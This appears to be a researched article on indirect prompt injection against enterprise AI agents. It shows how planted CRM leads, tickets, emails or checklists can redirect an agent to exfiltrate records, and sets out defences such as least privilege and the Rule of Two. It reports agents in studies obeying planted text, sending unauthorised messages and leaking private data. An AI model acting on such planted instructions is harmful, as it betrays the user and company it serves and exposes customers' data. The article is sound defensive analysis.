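# Planted instructions in company data: how records and documents can turn enterprise AI agents into a data leak

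## What a connected agent does and how a planted record can redirect it

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a database query or an email sender, to carry out a task. Companies connect agents to the systems that hold their records, such as customer relationship management (CRM) databases, mailboxes, file stores and document repositories. A connector lets an agent read from or write to one of these systems, and its permissions determine what the agent can do there. Outsiders write much of the text in these systems, including support tickets, emails and job applicants' CVs. If an outsider puts an instruction into that text, the agent may follow it using the permissions the company gave it, and may leak company records as a result. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. A planted record is the document, message or database entry that contains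 the instruction.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a fair picture of what such an agent can access. Its test companies use simulators of ten business products, including Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for support tickets, Slack for chat and Google Drive for documents. When an employee sends a request, the agent can read the data in every system and attempt any change the products allow, and no person reviews its actions beforehand. In the test, a gateway recorded and blocked every attempted change. The agent uses the simulators' tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to external tools. An MCP tool can declare that it only reads data, and Sadon and colleagues treated every MCP tool without that declaration as one that might write data.

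### One request, step by step

Suppose a sales employee asks an agent to summarise this week's new leads. A lead is a record of a possible customer, and this company collects many of its leads through a form on its public website. Anyone can fill in a name, an employer and a message, and the CRM stores the entry. The agent has one connector to the CRM and another that lets it send email. On an ordinary day the request runs like this:

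1. The employee types the request. The agent's software joins it to the system prompt, a block of standing instructions in which the developer has described the agent's job and its rules.
2. The model chooses a tool and writes a query for it, in this case for all leads from the past seven days. The software runs the query under the connector's permissions.
3. The CRM returns the matching records, and the software adds their text to the context window. This is the single stretch of text the model reads at once: instructions, the user's request and retrieved material together.
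4. The model works out what to do next. It may call another tool, for instance to check whether a lead's employer is already a customer, and the result of that call goes into the context window as well. This step can repeat many times.
5. The model writes the summary and the employee reads it.

The loop in the middle makes the system an agent. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, acts on each output and feeds the result into the next prompt.

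Suppose an attacker submits one of the week's leads and types into the message field an instruction to look up and send other records. Nothing happens when the CRM stores the entry, because the database treats it as ordinary text. The planted record reaches the agent at step 3, in the same batch and format as the genuine leads. At step 4, the model may ignore the instruction, mention in its summary that one lead contains an odd message, or act on the instruction by querying the CRM for records the employee never asked about and calling the email tool to send them out. Even if it does act on the instruction, the summary at step 5 can still be perfectly good. Sadon and colleagues note that an enterprise agent's answer may not show what the agent did, so anyone judging an agent has to examine its actions too.

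Moving data out of an organisation without permission is called exfiltration. In this example it is also zero-click, meaning that it needs no mistake by the victim, such as opening a message or following a link. The employee only asked for a summary of leads, which is presumably the kind of task the company connected the agent to do. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that researchers at Zenity Labs showed a similar route in a real product, Salesforce's Agentforce. Their attack used the SalesBleed weaknesses, which have since been fixed, and also began with a public lead form.

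For the attack to work, the query had to return the planted record, the model had to follow the instructions in it, the CRM connector had to have access to records beyond the week's leads, and the agent had to have a way to send those records out. How often models follow such instructions has to be measured.

The leads agent finds its material with an exact query. Many other agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before it answers. When an employee asks about the refund policy, for example, a search component picks the handful of passages that seem closest to the question. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* that one planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and that the attacker may have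 put it in the store long before. They assume the attacker is an outsider who doesn't need to break in and can write to the knowledge base through legitimate channels, such as product reviews and support tickets.

### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes it as a flaw in how developers build applications. They put their own instructions in the same prompt as untrusted content, which is text by someone who has no authority to instruct the agent. They then rely on the model's response as if a firm boundary separated the two. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. If an applicant writes an instruction into the CV, the system may follow it, although the recruiter supplied the CV only for assessment.

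In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types into a company's chatbot to try to make it reveal its system prompt or break its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material an agent will later read, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of the user. NIST distinguishes the two by what the attacker controls. A direct attack requires only the ability to query the model, while an indirect attack requires control over a resource the model takes in while running, such as a document or web page. The legitimate user is often the victim of an indirect attack. Having trusted staff does not prevent such an attack, since everyone with access to the agent in the leads example is honest.

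Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They noted that researchers had until then assumed that the person attacking the model was also the person prompting it. They argued that the line between data and instructions blurs once an application retrieves outside text, and they demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built themselves on GPT-4. Some attacks planted text in a source where a search would later retrieve it. Others could send the text to the target, for instance by emailing someone whose assistant processes the inbox. They also described a scenario they thought possible but had not yet seen in use, in which an assistant that reads email and has access to personal data sends messages on an attacker's instruction. The leads example is the same scenario with a CRM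 in place of the personal data.

Three years later, the same problem appears in tests of much more capable agents. In one group of tasks in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), the user asks the agent only to draft a reply and save it to a file for later review. A note that the agent reads during the task leads it to email the reply instead.

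*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying principle that permission to publish content does not imply authority to direct the user's agent. A public lead form lets anyone write into the CRM, but it was never meant to let them influence what the agent does. The ordinary controls on a CRM determine who may write or read a record, not whose text counts as an instruction.

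Wang and colleagues also show that an injection can do harm without leaking any data. Their attacker is a seller who controls only the description of its own product. Instructions in that description led a personal assistant to promote the product, using what it legitimately knew about the user to make the case. In one of three test environments, the share of decisions in which users chose the product rose by 77 percentage points. The users were language models, so the figure is weak evidence of how people would respond, but this doesn't affect the finding that the assistant served the seller's interests. NIST also lists disrupted service, corrupted output and the loss of private data as possible results of indirect injection.

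### Problems that look similar

Poisoning a model's training data is a different attack. The attacker gets material into the data from which developers train a model, which changes the model for every company that later uses it. In the leads example, the attacker never touches the model, and deleting the lead removes the instruction unless the agent has already copied it into a memory or another record. The terms are confusing partly because NIST uses "knowledge base poisoning" for planting documents in the store that a RAG system searches, which is a form of indirect injection. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for advice on agent security in January 2026, it listed models that encounter hostile data separately from models already compromised by poisoned training, according to CADE Project's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems*. A company has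 to ask its model supplier about poisoned training data, but only the company itself can find out who is able to write to its CRM.

Planting false facts is harder to separate from injection, since both use a record that someone wrote to mislead. In a test by Sadon and colleagues, a user asked for the status of a Zendesk ticket and told the agent to check two Slack channels for updates first. Zendesk listed the ticket as solved, but the researchers had planted messages in both channels claiming that it was open again. Of the 19 models tested, 16 reported it as open, in 47 of 57 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in all three of its runs, once while noting that Zendesk still showed the ticket as solved. Claude Opus 5.5 never reported it as open. The Slack messages did not need to give the agents an order, because the agents did the task the user had set but believed the wrong source. In the leads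 example, the equivalent would be a lead that claims its company has already signed a contract.

False facts can still cost money, because an agent that believes a customer's false claim to an approved credit may promise that credit. A company can often catch a false fact by checking it against the system that holds the official record, but it can't check an instruction this way. The distinction also affects how to read test results. Sadon and colleagues report in their abstract that models followed "planted instructions" in 266 runs, but the body of the paper defines a plant as a record whose content is false. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents obeyed an attacker's command, let alone how often they sent data out.

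Stealing data with a stolen login or access token is the most familiar of these problems, and there were large examples in 2026. Many business applications connect through OAuth, which lets one application act inside another using a token instead of a password. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) describes how a criminal group first tricked Salesforce users into authorising a malicious application, then targeted suppliers whose products connect to Salesforce. With tokens or similar secrets from suppliers such as Salesloft, Gainsight and Klue, the group could open the Salesforce data of hundreds of the suppliers' customers. Reports put the number of victims at up to 700 over a year. Millward's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (2026) reports that Klue detected unauthorised activity on 12 June and that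 the exposed data included Salesforce records of the security companies Huntress and Tanium.

The result of token theft can look the same as in the leads example, where a stranger gets customer records and no flaw in Salesforce explains it. A thief with a token queries the CRM directly, which works whether or not the company uses AI. Someone who plants a record never logs in and instead relies on the agent to query the CRM. The agent has valid access and acts on behalf of an employee who is entitled to use it, so changing passwords and cancelling stolen tokens would not help. However, an agent's connector also needs credentials, and a thief can steal those too.

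### What there is to decide

Someone responsible for such a system has to make separate decisions about whether to connect an agent, which stores it can access, and what powers it has. The sales team's agent might read only the leads table or the whole CRM. It might have no email tool, or it might have one that sends messages on its own or only after an employee approves each one. The company controls these settings, and they determine most of what a planted record could achieve in the example, where the attacker controls only the text of one lead.

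The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would rule out most agents with access to a customer database, but many companies clearly use such agents anyway.

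David C leaves more room for judgement. He regards language models as "inherently confusable" and expects some risk of injection to remain whatever the developer does, so the developer's task is to reduce its likelihood and impact. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. To estimate the impact, he suggests assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct use of the agent's tools. For the leads agent, this means assuming that any stranger who fills in the web form can search the CRM as widely as the agent can and send email from the company's account.

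## Why models treat retrieved text as instructions

In the leads example, the context window holds the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's message. The agent's software converts this text into a single sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model works with. Everything the model does next depends on the whole sequence.

### One sequence of tokens

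The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, which it looks up in one large table. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, point out that a word gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. "Send" in the developer's instructions and "send" in a lead are identical at this stage. The sequence then passes through many layers. In each layer, a step known as attention updates every position with a weighted mix of information from other positions. When the model is about to choose an action, that mix can include material from the system prompt, the request and the lead. Pant and colleagues write it as a sum:

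*update = contribution from trusted text + contribution from untrusted text*

The later layers receive only the total, so the untrusted part can affect a decision to call the email tool. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that the model therefore has to infer which text is an instruction from its position, its formatting and the statistical patterns it learned in training.

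Developers try to help by having the software put role markers around each part, showing where the system prompt, the user's message or a tool's result begins and ends. The application adds these markers, so an outsider filling in a web form normally can't. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ties authority to the markers. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority, and the model should ignore instructions in them unless someone higher up has delegated authority to them. The leads agent should therefore treat the planted lead only as information. OpenAI announced a reorganised version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it similar to the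 old one in philosophy and practice.

The ranking describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI trains them to follow it. Training is a much weaker safeguard than an access control. When someone without permission queries a database, separate code checks the permission and refuses the query. No such check separates a tool result from the rest of the model's input. A role marker is part of the same input sequence, and its effect depends on what the model learned from examples. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

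Training also works against the markers to some extent. Developers train models to follow instructions because that makes them useful, and then have to train them not to follow some instructions that look much the same.

### What retrieval leaves out

The leads agent's CRM query returns whole records, usually with field names, so the model may be able to tell that a passage came from a field where strangers write messages. An agent that uses RAG often has less information about where a passage came from.

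Before anyone asks a question, a typical RAG system cuts each document into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks about refunds, the system converts the question in the same way and picks the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's.

Retrieval can strip a passage of the information that shows where it came from. Splitting up a document separates a paragraph from its title page, its folder and any note that it is a draft or a customer's own words. The software then ranks passages by similarity to the question, regardless of their authority, so a stranger's support ticket about refunds can rank above the finance team's refund policy, especially if the stranger uses the words an employee would use. The software pastes the ticket and the policy next to each other in the same format. Unless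 the developer keeps the author and source attached, the model gets two passages about refunds with no indication of who wrote either.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that the same instruction can be trustworthy in the official part of a website's interface and malicious in a user review. Someone looking at the page sees the difference at once, but a chunk cut from the reviews may contain nothing to show that it was a review.

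A passage can also seem more trustworthy than it is because of how it arrives. The agent searched for company documents with the company's own tool, and the tool returned this passage. Ahmed and colleagues argue that models often trust retrieved content implicitly because it comes through a path the system controls. The system prompt probably adds to this, since developers commonly tell such an assistant to base its answers on search results. That instruction is sensible for the refund policy, but it also applies to the planted ticket.

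The document store may hold the missing information, because many repositories record who uploaded a file and when. A developer can attach this information to each chunk, but it then becomes more text in the same sequence, and the model still has to learn to take it into account.

### How models infer who is speaking

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wanted to read from a model's internal activity which role it had assigned to a piece of text. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from that activity which role marker surrounded a passage. In ordinary conversations, text marked as the user's also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could learn the style instead of the marker. The researchers therefore took ordinary web text and wrapped identical passages in the markers for five roles: system, user, tool result, the model's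 reasoning and its answer. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the markers' effect on the model's internal activity.

They applied these probes to users' messages from 200 real conversations, in four open models. In one condition they put the messages inside tool markers, which roughly matches what happens when an attacker writes a command into a record. The probes still gave the user role a probability of 76–88%, depending on the model, and the tool role no more than 20%. If the markers governed how the model represents text, the probes should have identified nearly all of it as tool output.

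The probes responded to style even though they had learned nothing about it. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models represent "marked as user text" and "sounds like a user" in much the same way, and that style overrides the markers when the two conflict. They call this role confusion. A smaller test on one conversation fits this conclusion, as text in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% inside user markers.

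Role confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. The researchers put the same exfiltration command into web pages, varied the text around it using 212 templates, and asked an agent to summarise the pages. They grouped 1,000 attempts by how strongly the probe identified the command as user text, which could be measured before the model wrote anything. The success rate rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

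This result alone doesn't prove that role confusion caused the successes, since some of the more user-like templates may also have been more persuasive for other reasons. A separate experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning, then had another model reword it to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument the same. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

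Probes need access to a model's internals, so the direct measurements cover only open models of about 20 to 120 billion parameters, while many companies use larger, closed ones. Text that imitated reasoning also worked against several closed OpenAI models, which suggests that they share the weakness, but nobody has published probe measurements for them.

The finding means that correct labelling by the agent's software isn't enough to protect a company. If a planted lead reads like an employee's request, the model may give it some of an employee's authority, even though the software marked it as a tool result. Adding more rules to the system prompt may also help less than a developer expects, because Ye and colleagues found that the later text came in the sequence, the less it registered as system instructions, and that inserting system markers made no difference.

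### Why the SQL remedy doesn't carry over

Many security teams will compare this to SQL injection, a familiar attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a developer builds a query by joining a command to whatever a visitor types into a search box, a visitor who types SQL can change the command and may be able to extract or alter the whole database.

The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the developer sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value for the gap. Because the command and the text are separate, the database never interprets the text as an instruction, whatever it contains. This kind of separation lets a CRM safely store a planted lead, even if the same text later redirects an agent that reads it.

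David C argues that a language model does not separate commands from values as a database does. It only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can try to detect injections, train models to prioritise instructions, or mark some text as data, but in his view these methods all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He therefore expects some risk to remain, whereas parameterised queries can properly prevent SQL injection.

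He calls the comparison dangerous because of how SQL injection played out. The attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on SQL and few had dealt with the problem. Better defaults made the attacks rare only after a decade of breaches. He fears that companies are now building generative AI into most of their applications the same way, and this time there may be no complete fix later.

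Pant and colleagues try to turn this into a proof. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate it can achieve is

*½ × (1 − TV)*

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of representation differ. It runs from 0, when their distributions are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the ideal observer is wrong 5% of the time, and the error reaches zero only when there is no overlap at all. Pant and colleagues add two further points: untrusted text enters the computations that control tools, and a finite amount of training can't cover every way of encoding the same content. They conclude that no method working purely inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention.

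The proof has three limitations. First, it depends partly on an assumption. Trusted and untrusted text clearly overlap in the initial embeddings because they use the same words, but Pant and colleagues assume that they also overlap in the later layers, where the model has taken context into account. Ye and colleagues' measurements make that assumption plausible, at least for the models they probed. Second, the theorem gives no failure rate, so it is compatible with a model that fails half the time and with one that fails once in a billion times. Third, the theorem concerns only whether a model's decisions stay the same when the same content is encoded differently, and a model that obeyed every planted instruction in every encoding would meet that requirement.

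The theorem also does not apply if separate components process trusted and untrusted text, if the model's structure blocks attention between them, or if software outside the model decides whether a tool may run. David C is pessimistic about current language models, but his article does not rule out a different kind. Pant and colleagues compare the problem to buffer overflows, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data as if it were a program. Computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and engineers needed roughly three decades of layered changes to hardware, operating systems and programming languages to bring those attacks under control.

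### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a directory so it could record usage statistics there, and that directory also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

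The customer had no right to change that file but broke no access control, because the operating system checked the compiler's permission to write there, and the compiler had it. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which one it was using. The leads agent is in the same position because the CRM checks the agent's permission to search, not the stranger's.

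Hardy also explains that the code for writing the debugging file was correct when it was written, and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler an extra permission. Similarly, an agent that only reads leads and writes summaries may be fairly harmless, but can become unsafe when someone gives it an email tool, even if nothing else changes.

Hardy could fix the compiler's problem by replacing file names with capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and didn't have one. The compiler would have used Tymshare's authority only for the statistics. But nobody can rely on a language model to keep track of whose request it is carrying out, which is why David C regards it as inherently confusable. Software around the model can still limit what the agent is authorized to do.

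### What better models can learn

Models may learn to tell retrieved text from instructions as they improve, and there is good evidence that some already resist ordinary injections. When Ye and colleagues gave agents ordinary injections in web pages, most of the models they tested complied 0–2% of the time. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) ran two models on about 4,300 emails containing human-written injections, and neither model sent a single message in response. A company that judged the risk by how well crude attacks worked in 2023 would overestimate how often they work on a current agent.

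Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist planted instructions. It can recognise that text comes from a tool, which should work against any attack, or that text resembles a known attack, which works only until someone writes a new one. They conclude that current models rely on recognising known attacks. Their probes support this, as do the results of human attackers who adapt to the target, who have repeatedly reached success rates of 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

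Training can also make a model better at resisting recognisable injections but worse at judging what its user authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injections. The user asked each model only to read and summarise emails, so it should not have sent anything. When an email claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, the original model replied in 54% of cases and SecAlign in 88%. This result covers one training method and one older model, so it is weak evidence about what training could achieve in general.

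If developers built a model that could always identify the source of every word, the leads example would be largely safe. Nobody needs the agent to follow instructions from a lead, so the model could treat everything in the message field as information.

### When the agent has to follow a document

Suppose an account manager asks an agent to set up a new customer by following the onboarding checklist in a shared folder. The checklist tells the agent to create an account, file the signed contract and email a welcome pack to the customer. These are instructions in a retrieved document, and the agent has to follow them to do the job. Someone with access to the folder then adds a step that sends a copy of the contract to an outside address. A company might have a legitimate reason for such a step, such as having a law firm keep copies. Even if the agent knew exactly where the text came from,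 it couldn't tell from that alone whether to follow the new step, because the step is part of the checklist the account manager told it to follow.

OpenAI's 2025 specification allows for this kind of delegation. In one example, which is similar to the checklist, a user asks the assistant to follow security procedures on a company wiki. OpenAI warns that an attacker may have altered the page since the user last looked at it. When the origin of an instruction is unclear, the assistant should ask the user before doing anything potentially harmful. This helps with an occasional risky step, but an agent that asked about every line of a checklist would save little time.

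Agents also need documents to influence them in less obvious ways. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that retrieval has little value if the retrieved material can't affect the answer. Li and colleagues observe that most instructions in outside content are harmless and often necessary, such as a checkout page that asks the buyer to log in first. When they tested filters for injected instructions on such tasks, some blocked so many helpful instructions that the agents completed almost none of them.

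Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested whether agents can pick out the right instructions. They took 89 computing tasks, removed a necessary detail from the user's request and put it in a file or other output that the agent would come across. They placed an unrelated instruction beside it that the agent should ignore. An agent's score was the rate at which it completed the task after seeing the detail, multiplied by the rate at which it ignored the unrelated instruction. GPT-5.5 solved 73% of the original tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 70%, but on the new test GPT-5.5 scored 23% and Opus scored 72%. GPT-5.5 used the necessary detail more often than Opus did, but it usually carried out the unrelated instruction as well.

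The gap between two equally capable models suggests that general progress may not solve the problem, but that developers can train for this kind of selectivity. The unrelated instructions were harmless, such as creating a marker file, and GPT-5.5 might well have refused to send out customer records. But the extra step in the onboarding checklist is harder to reject than those instructions because it fits its task.

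*You Told Me to Do It* (2026) reports that instructions planted in project documentation led a commercially deployed agent following it to send out private data in up to 85% of attempts. None of the 15 people who reviewed the documents under realistic conditions noticed the instructions, so a company can't assume that an employee who glances over a checklist would catch a bad step.

Agents can also treat permission for one step as permission for another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents 100 email threads in which a colleague asked for two things: an internal task that the agent's principal had authorised, and a message to an outsider that the principal had not authorised. Depending on the model, agents sent the outside message in 6% to 65% of cases. When the principal stated that external messages needed approval, two of the three models stopped sending them, and the third model's rate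 fell to 12%. Clear limits from the user seem to help a great deal, but the account manager has to think of the limit before the agent reads the checklist.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also explain why greater intelligence can't fully remove the problem. Suppose the company's legal team added the step about the outside address in one situation and an attacker added it in another, and the two look identical to the agent. The agent must then follow the step with the same probability, *p*, in both. It carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly blocks the genuine step with probability 1 − *p*, so lowering one error rate raises the other by the same amount. A more intelligent model faces the same trade-off because it still has no evidence to tell the two situations apart.

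The argument applies only when the two situations are indistinguishable, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can check. In their experiments, an automated attacker forged evidence of the user's approval and got an email assistant to send an unauthorised message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The attacker could read the assistant's system prompt and revise its emails repeatedly, which a stranger usually can't do. But the assistant also couldn't check whether the user had approved anything. For the onboarding checklist, a company could give the agent the file's edit history, require the process owner to approve changes, or have the agent ask the account manager before it sends a contract to a new address.

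## Mapping who can write to the data, what the agent can reach and how data can leave

No current model reliably ignores instructions in the material it reads, so a company deciding whether to connect an agent has to examine the deployment as well as the model. It can do this with three lists. The writers list names everyone who can put text into each connected store, meaning any CRM, mailbox, file store or document repository the agent can read. The reach list covers what the agent can read and do, and under whose identity. The exits list covers the routes by which the agent's output or actions can carry data outside, called exit channels. A planted record can cause a leak only if a path runs from a writer, through the agent's reach, to an exit.

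### Who can write to each store

Access reviews usually check who can open a record. In the leads example, that might be a dozen salespeople, but anyone with a web browser can add a record. An attacker doesn't need read access because the agent reads the record, so tightening the staff's read permissions would not reduce the number of outsiders who could attack.

The CRM's write permissions can mislead too. A web form typically saves its entries through an account that belongs to the website, so the CRM's settings show one approved integration and not the public behind it. Whoever compiles the list has to trace text back to the people who compose it:

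- Public web forms: anyone at all, including job applicants and people who use a contact form.
- Inbound mail: anyone who knows or guesses an address. Attachments count as well.
- Support tickets: customers, and often anyone who emails the support address.
- Externally shared files: suppliers, clients and contractors with edit rights, plus anyone who has an open editing link.
- Synced third-party applications: everyone who can write in the other application, such as people who answer a survey that feeds the CRM.
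- Staff: employees who can edit something that a colleague's agent will read, including colleagues with far more access than they have.
- Compromised accounts: a thief who has taken over the account of anyone above.

One shortcut, from *Agent-Sentry*, a 2026 paper on limiting what agents do, is to sort the agent's reading tools by who controls the content they return. For an email client, the paper counts tools that fetch contacts and drafts as trusted, and those that read emails and attachments as untrusted. This is quick but coarse, because a draft reply often quotes the message it answers, and a contact entry may have come from a stranger's email signature. In a CRM, staff may fill in one field of a record and a stranger the next, so it is worth classifying each field separately where the data store allows it.

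Compromised accounts are the hardest group to deal with because their messages look legitimate. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested an accounts-payable system with a malicious email that came from a supplier's usual address and carried a genuine invoice, as if an attacker had taken over the supplier's mailbox. An agent that read mail only from known suppliers would still have read it. A company can't take its staff and suppliers off the list of writers, but it can record how many of them can edit each store. A policy folder that five people can edit is a much smaller risk than a wiki that everyone can edit.

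### What the agent can reach, and as whom

The reach list needs an entry for each connector, with the data it can read, the actions it allows and the identity it uses. Under delegated identity, the agent acts with the rights of the employee who made the request, and the CRM blocks anything that employee couldn't open. Under a service account, the agent uses its own account for all users, which tends to have broad access because it has to cover everyone's needs.

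If the agent uses a service account, a planted record can direct it to anything the account can open, even when the employee asking the question has very limited access. The application can filter results for each user, but the protection then depends on the application's code rather than on the data store. Delegated identity, where the agent acts with the employee's own permissions, limits the damage to what that employee could have done. This limit varies with the employee, so the same planted document can expose far more when the finance director's question retrieves it than when a receptionist's does. An attacker whose document reaches many users needs only one of them to have wide access.

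Delegated identity also does not solve the confused deputy problem, because a stranger's text can still cause the agent to act with a real employee's rights. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre goes further, suggesting that a model that processes emails from outsiders should not have access to privileged tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. This ties the agent's powers to the author of the text rather than to the employee. Applied strictly, it would leave the leads agent with almost no powers while it reads the message field.

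Many agents have more access than their tasks require. Alhindi describes a 2025 attack on a connector to GitHub, a service that stores software code. An agent was reading problem reports that anyone could file on a public project, and one report led it to copy data from private projects into public view. The agent could reach that data because its access token covered all of the user's projects.

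Alhindi also measured how much difference excess permissions make, using AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instruction in the data an agent's tools return. The test ran 249 attack cases in banking and Slack tasks three times each. When the agent could call every function, attacks succeeded in 48% of runs. When the operating system blocked every function the user's task didn't need, they succeeded in 7%. Under attack, the agent completed 43% of its tasks with the restrictions and 46% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

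The figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in a company. Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's solution, whereas a company has to grant permissions before it knows what an employee will ask. The model, GPT-4o mini, is also old and small. Every attack that still succeeded used only functions the task needed. About half named the attacker as the recipient in the payment function, which the agent had so that it could pay a bill.

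An entry such as "can send email" is too vague for the reach list, because an agent that can email any address is far more dangerous than one that can email only the employee who asked. Entries for reading need to be just as specific. The agent in *AgenticRAG* (2026), designed for company knowledge bases, searches for relevant files, looks for particular text inside them, and can open the full content if the search results are insufficient. It can therefore reach the whole store, not just the few passages that one search would return.

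### How data can leave

An agent without an email tool may still have several ways to send data out. If a chat window displays an image held on an outside server, the employee's browser requests it automatically, and that request can carry data. A link can do the same, although someone has to click it. Data can also leave through chat channels with outside guests, calendar invitations, replies to support tickets, and files that the agent saves in a folder a client can open. Code that the agent runs may have network access, and searches and calls to other companies' services can carry data too.

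The list of ways a tool could send data out will probably never be complete. Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) describes them as "almost limitless". Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", had by then listed more than a dozen commercial products in which such attacks had worked. Vendors usually responded by blocking the route the data had taken. A company that combines tools from several suppliers has to find and block these routes itself, since no single supplier knows about the combination.

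Two questions help to find ways for data to leave that a list of the agent's tools would miss. The first is whether anyone outside the company can see what the agent writes. A comment on a support ticket may look internal but appear on the customer's page, and if the user is a customer, the agent's answer itself sends data outside the company. The second is whether any software fetches something from outside when it displays or processes the agent's output, as can happen with images and link previews.

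### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's lethal trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The writers list shows whether an agent reads untrusted content, the reach list shows whether it can access private data, and the exits list shows whether it can communicate externally. If any one of the three is missing, an attacker can't use a planted record to steal data, however the model behaves.

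Some current models resisted nearly all ordinary injections in the tests by Ye and colleagues, so Willison's claim that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that has all three is too strong for them. But his advice to avoid the combination doesn't depend on attacks being easy. He is suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying and 95% is a failing grade in web security. Companies can also ban the combination in their permission rules. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes an example company that doesn't let an agent with permission to read its database also send external email or make web requests.

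Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of the following in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a CRM record. If a task needs all three properties within one context window, the agent should not work unsupervised, and a person will usually have to approve its actions. Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. Its developers could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or B by keeping sensitive data away from it. They could remove C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft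 before it is sent.

The rule also allows an agent to change its configuration partway through a task. For instance, it could search the web without access to private data, then have its external communication permanently switched off before it opens internal systems. Any planted text from the web stays in the context window after the switch. That text can no longer cause a leak, but it can influence what the agent tells the user, and it could do more harm if the agent can still edit records.

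The two frameworks differ most over altered and deleted records. Suppose the company removes every exit from the leads agent but still lets it edit the CRM. The agent would no longer have the full trifecta, but a planted lead could still get it to overwrite customers' delivery addresses or delete open deals. The Rule of Two counts permission to edit as part of property C, so this agent would still have all three properties. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed this broader property because his trifecta covers only data theft.

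A diagram in Meta's article labelled the combination of A and C as safe, but Willison soon objected, in an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, that it can do harm without any private data. For example, if an agent reads customer reviews and updates the company's public website, a planted review could make it publish something false. Meta also leaves readers to decide whether a CRM counts as a "sensitive system". A company that decides it doesn't could comply with the rule while running an agent that strangers can use to change customer records.

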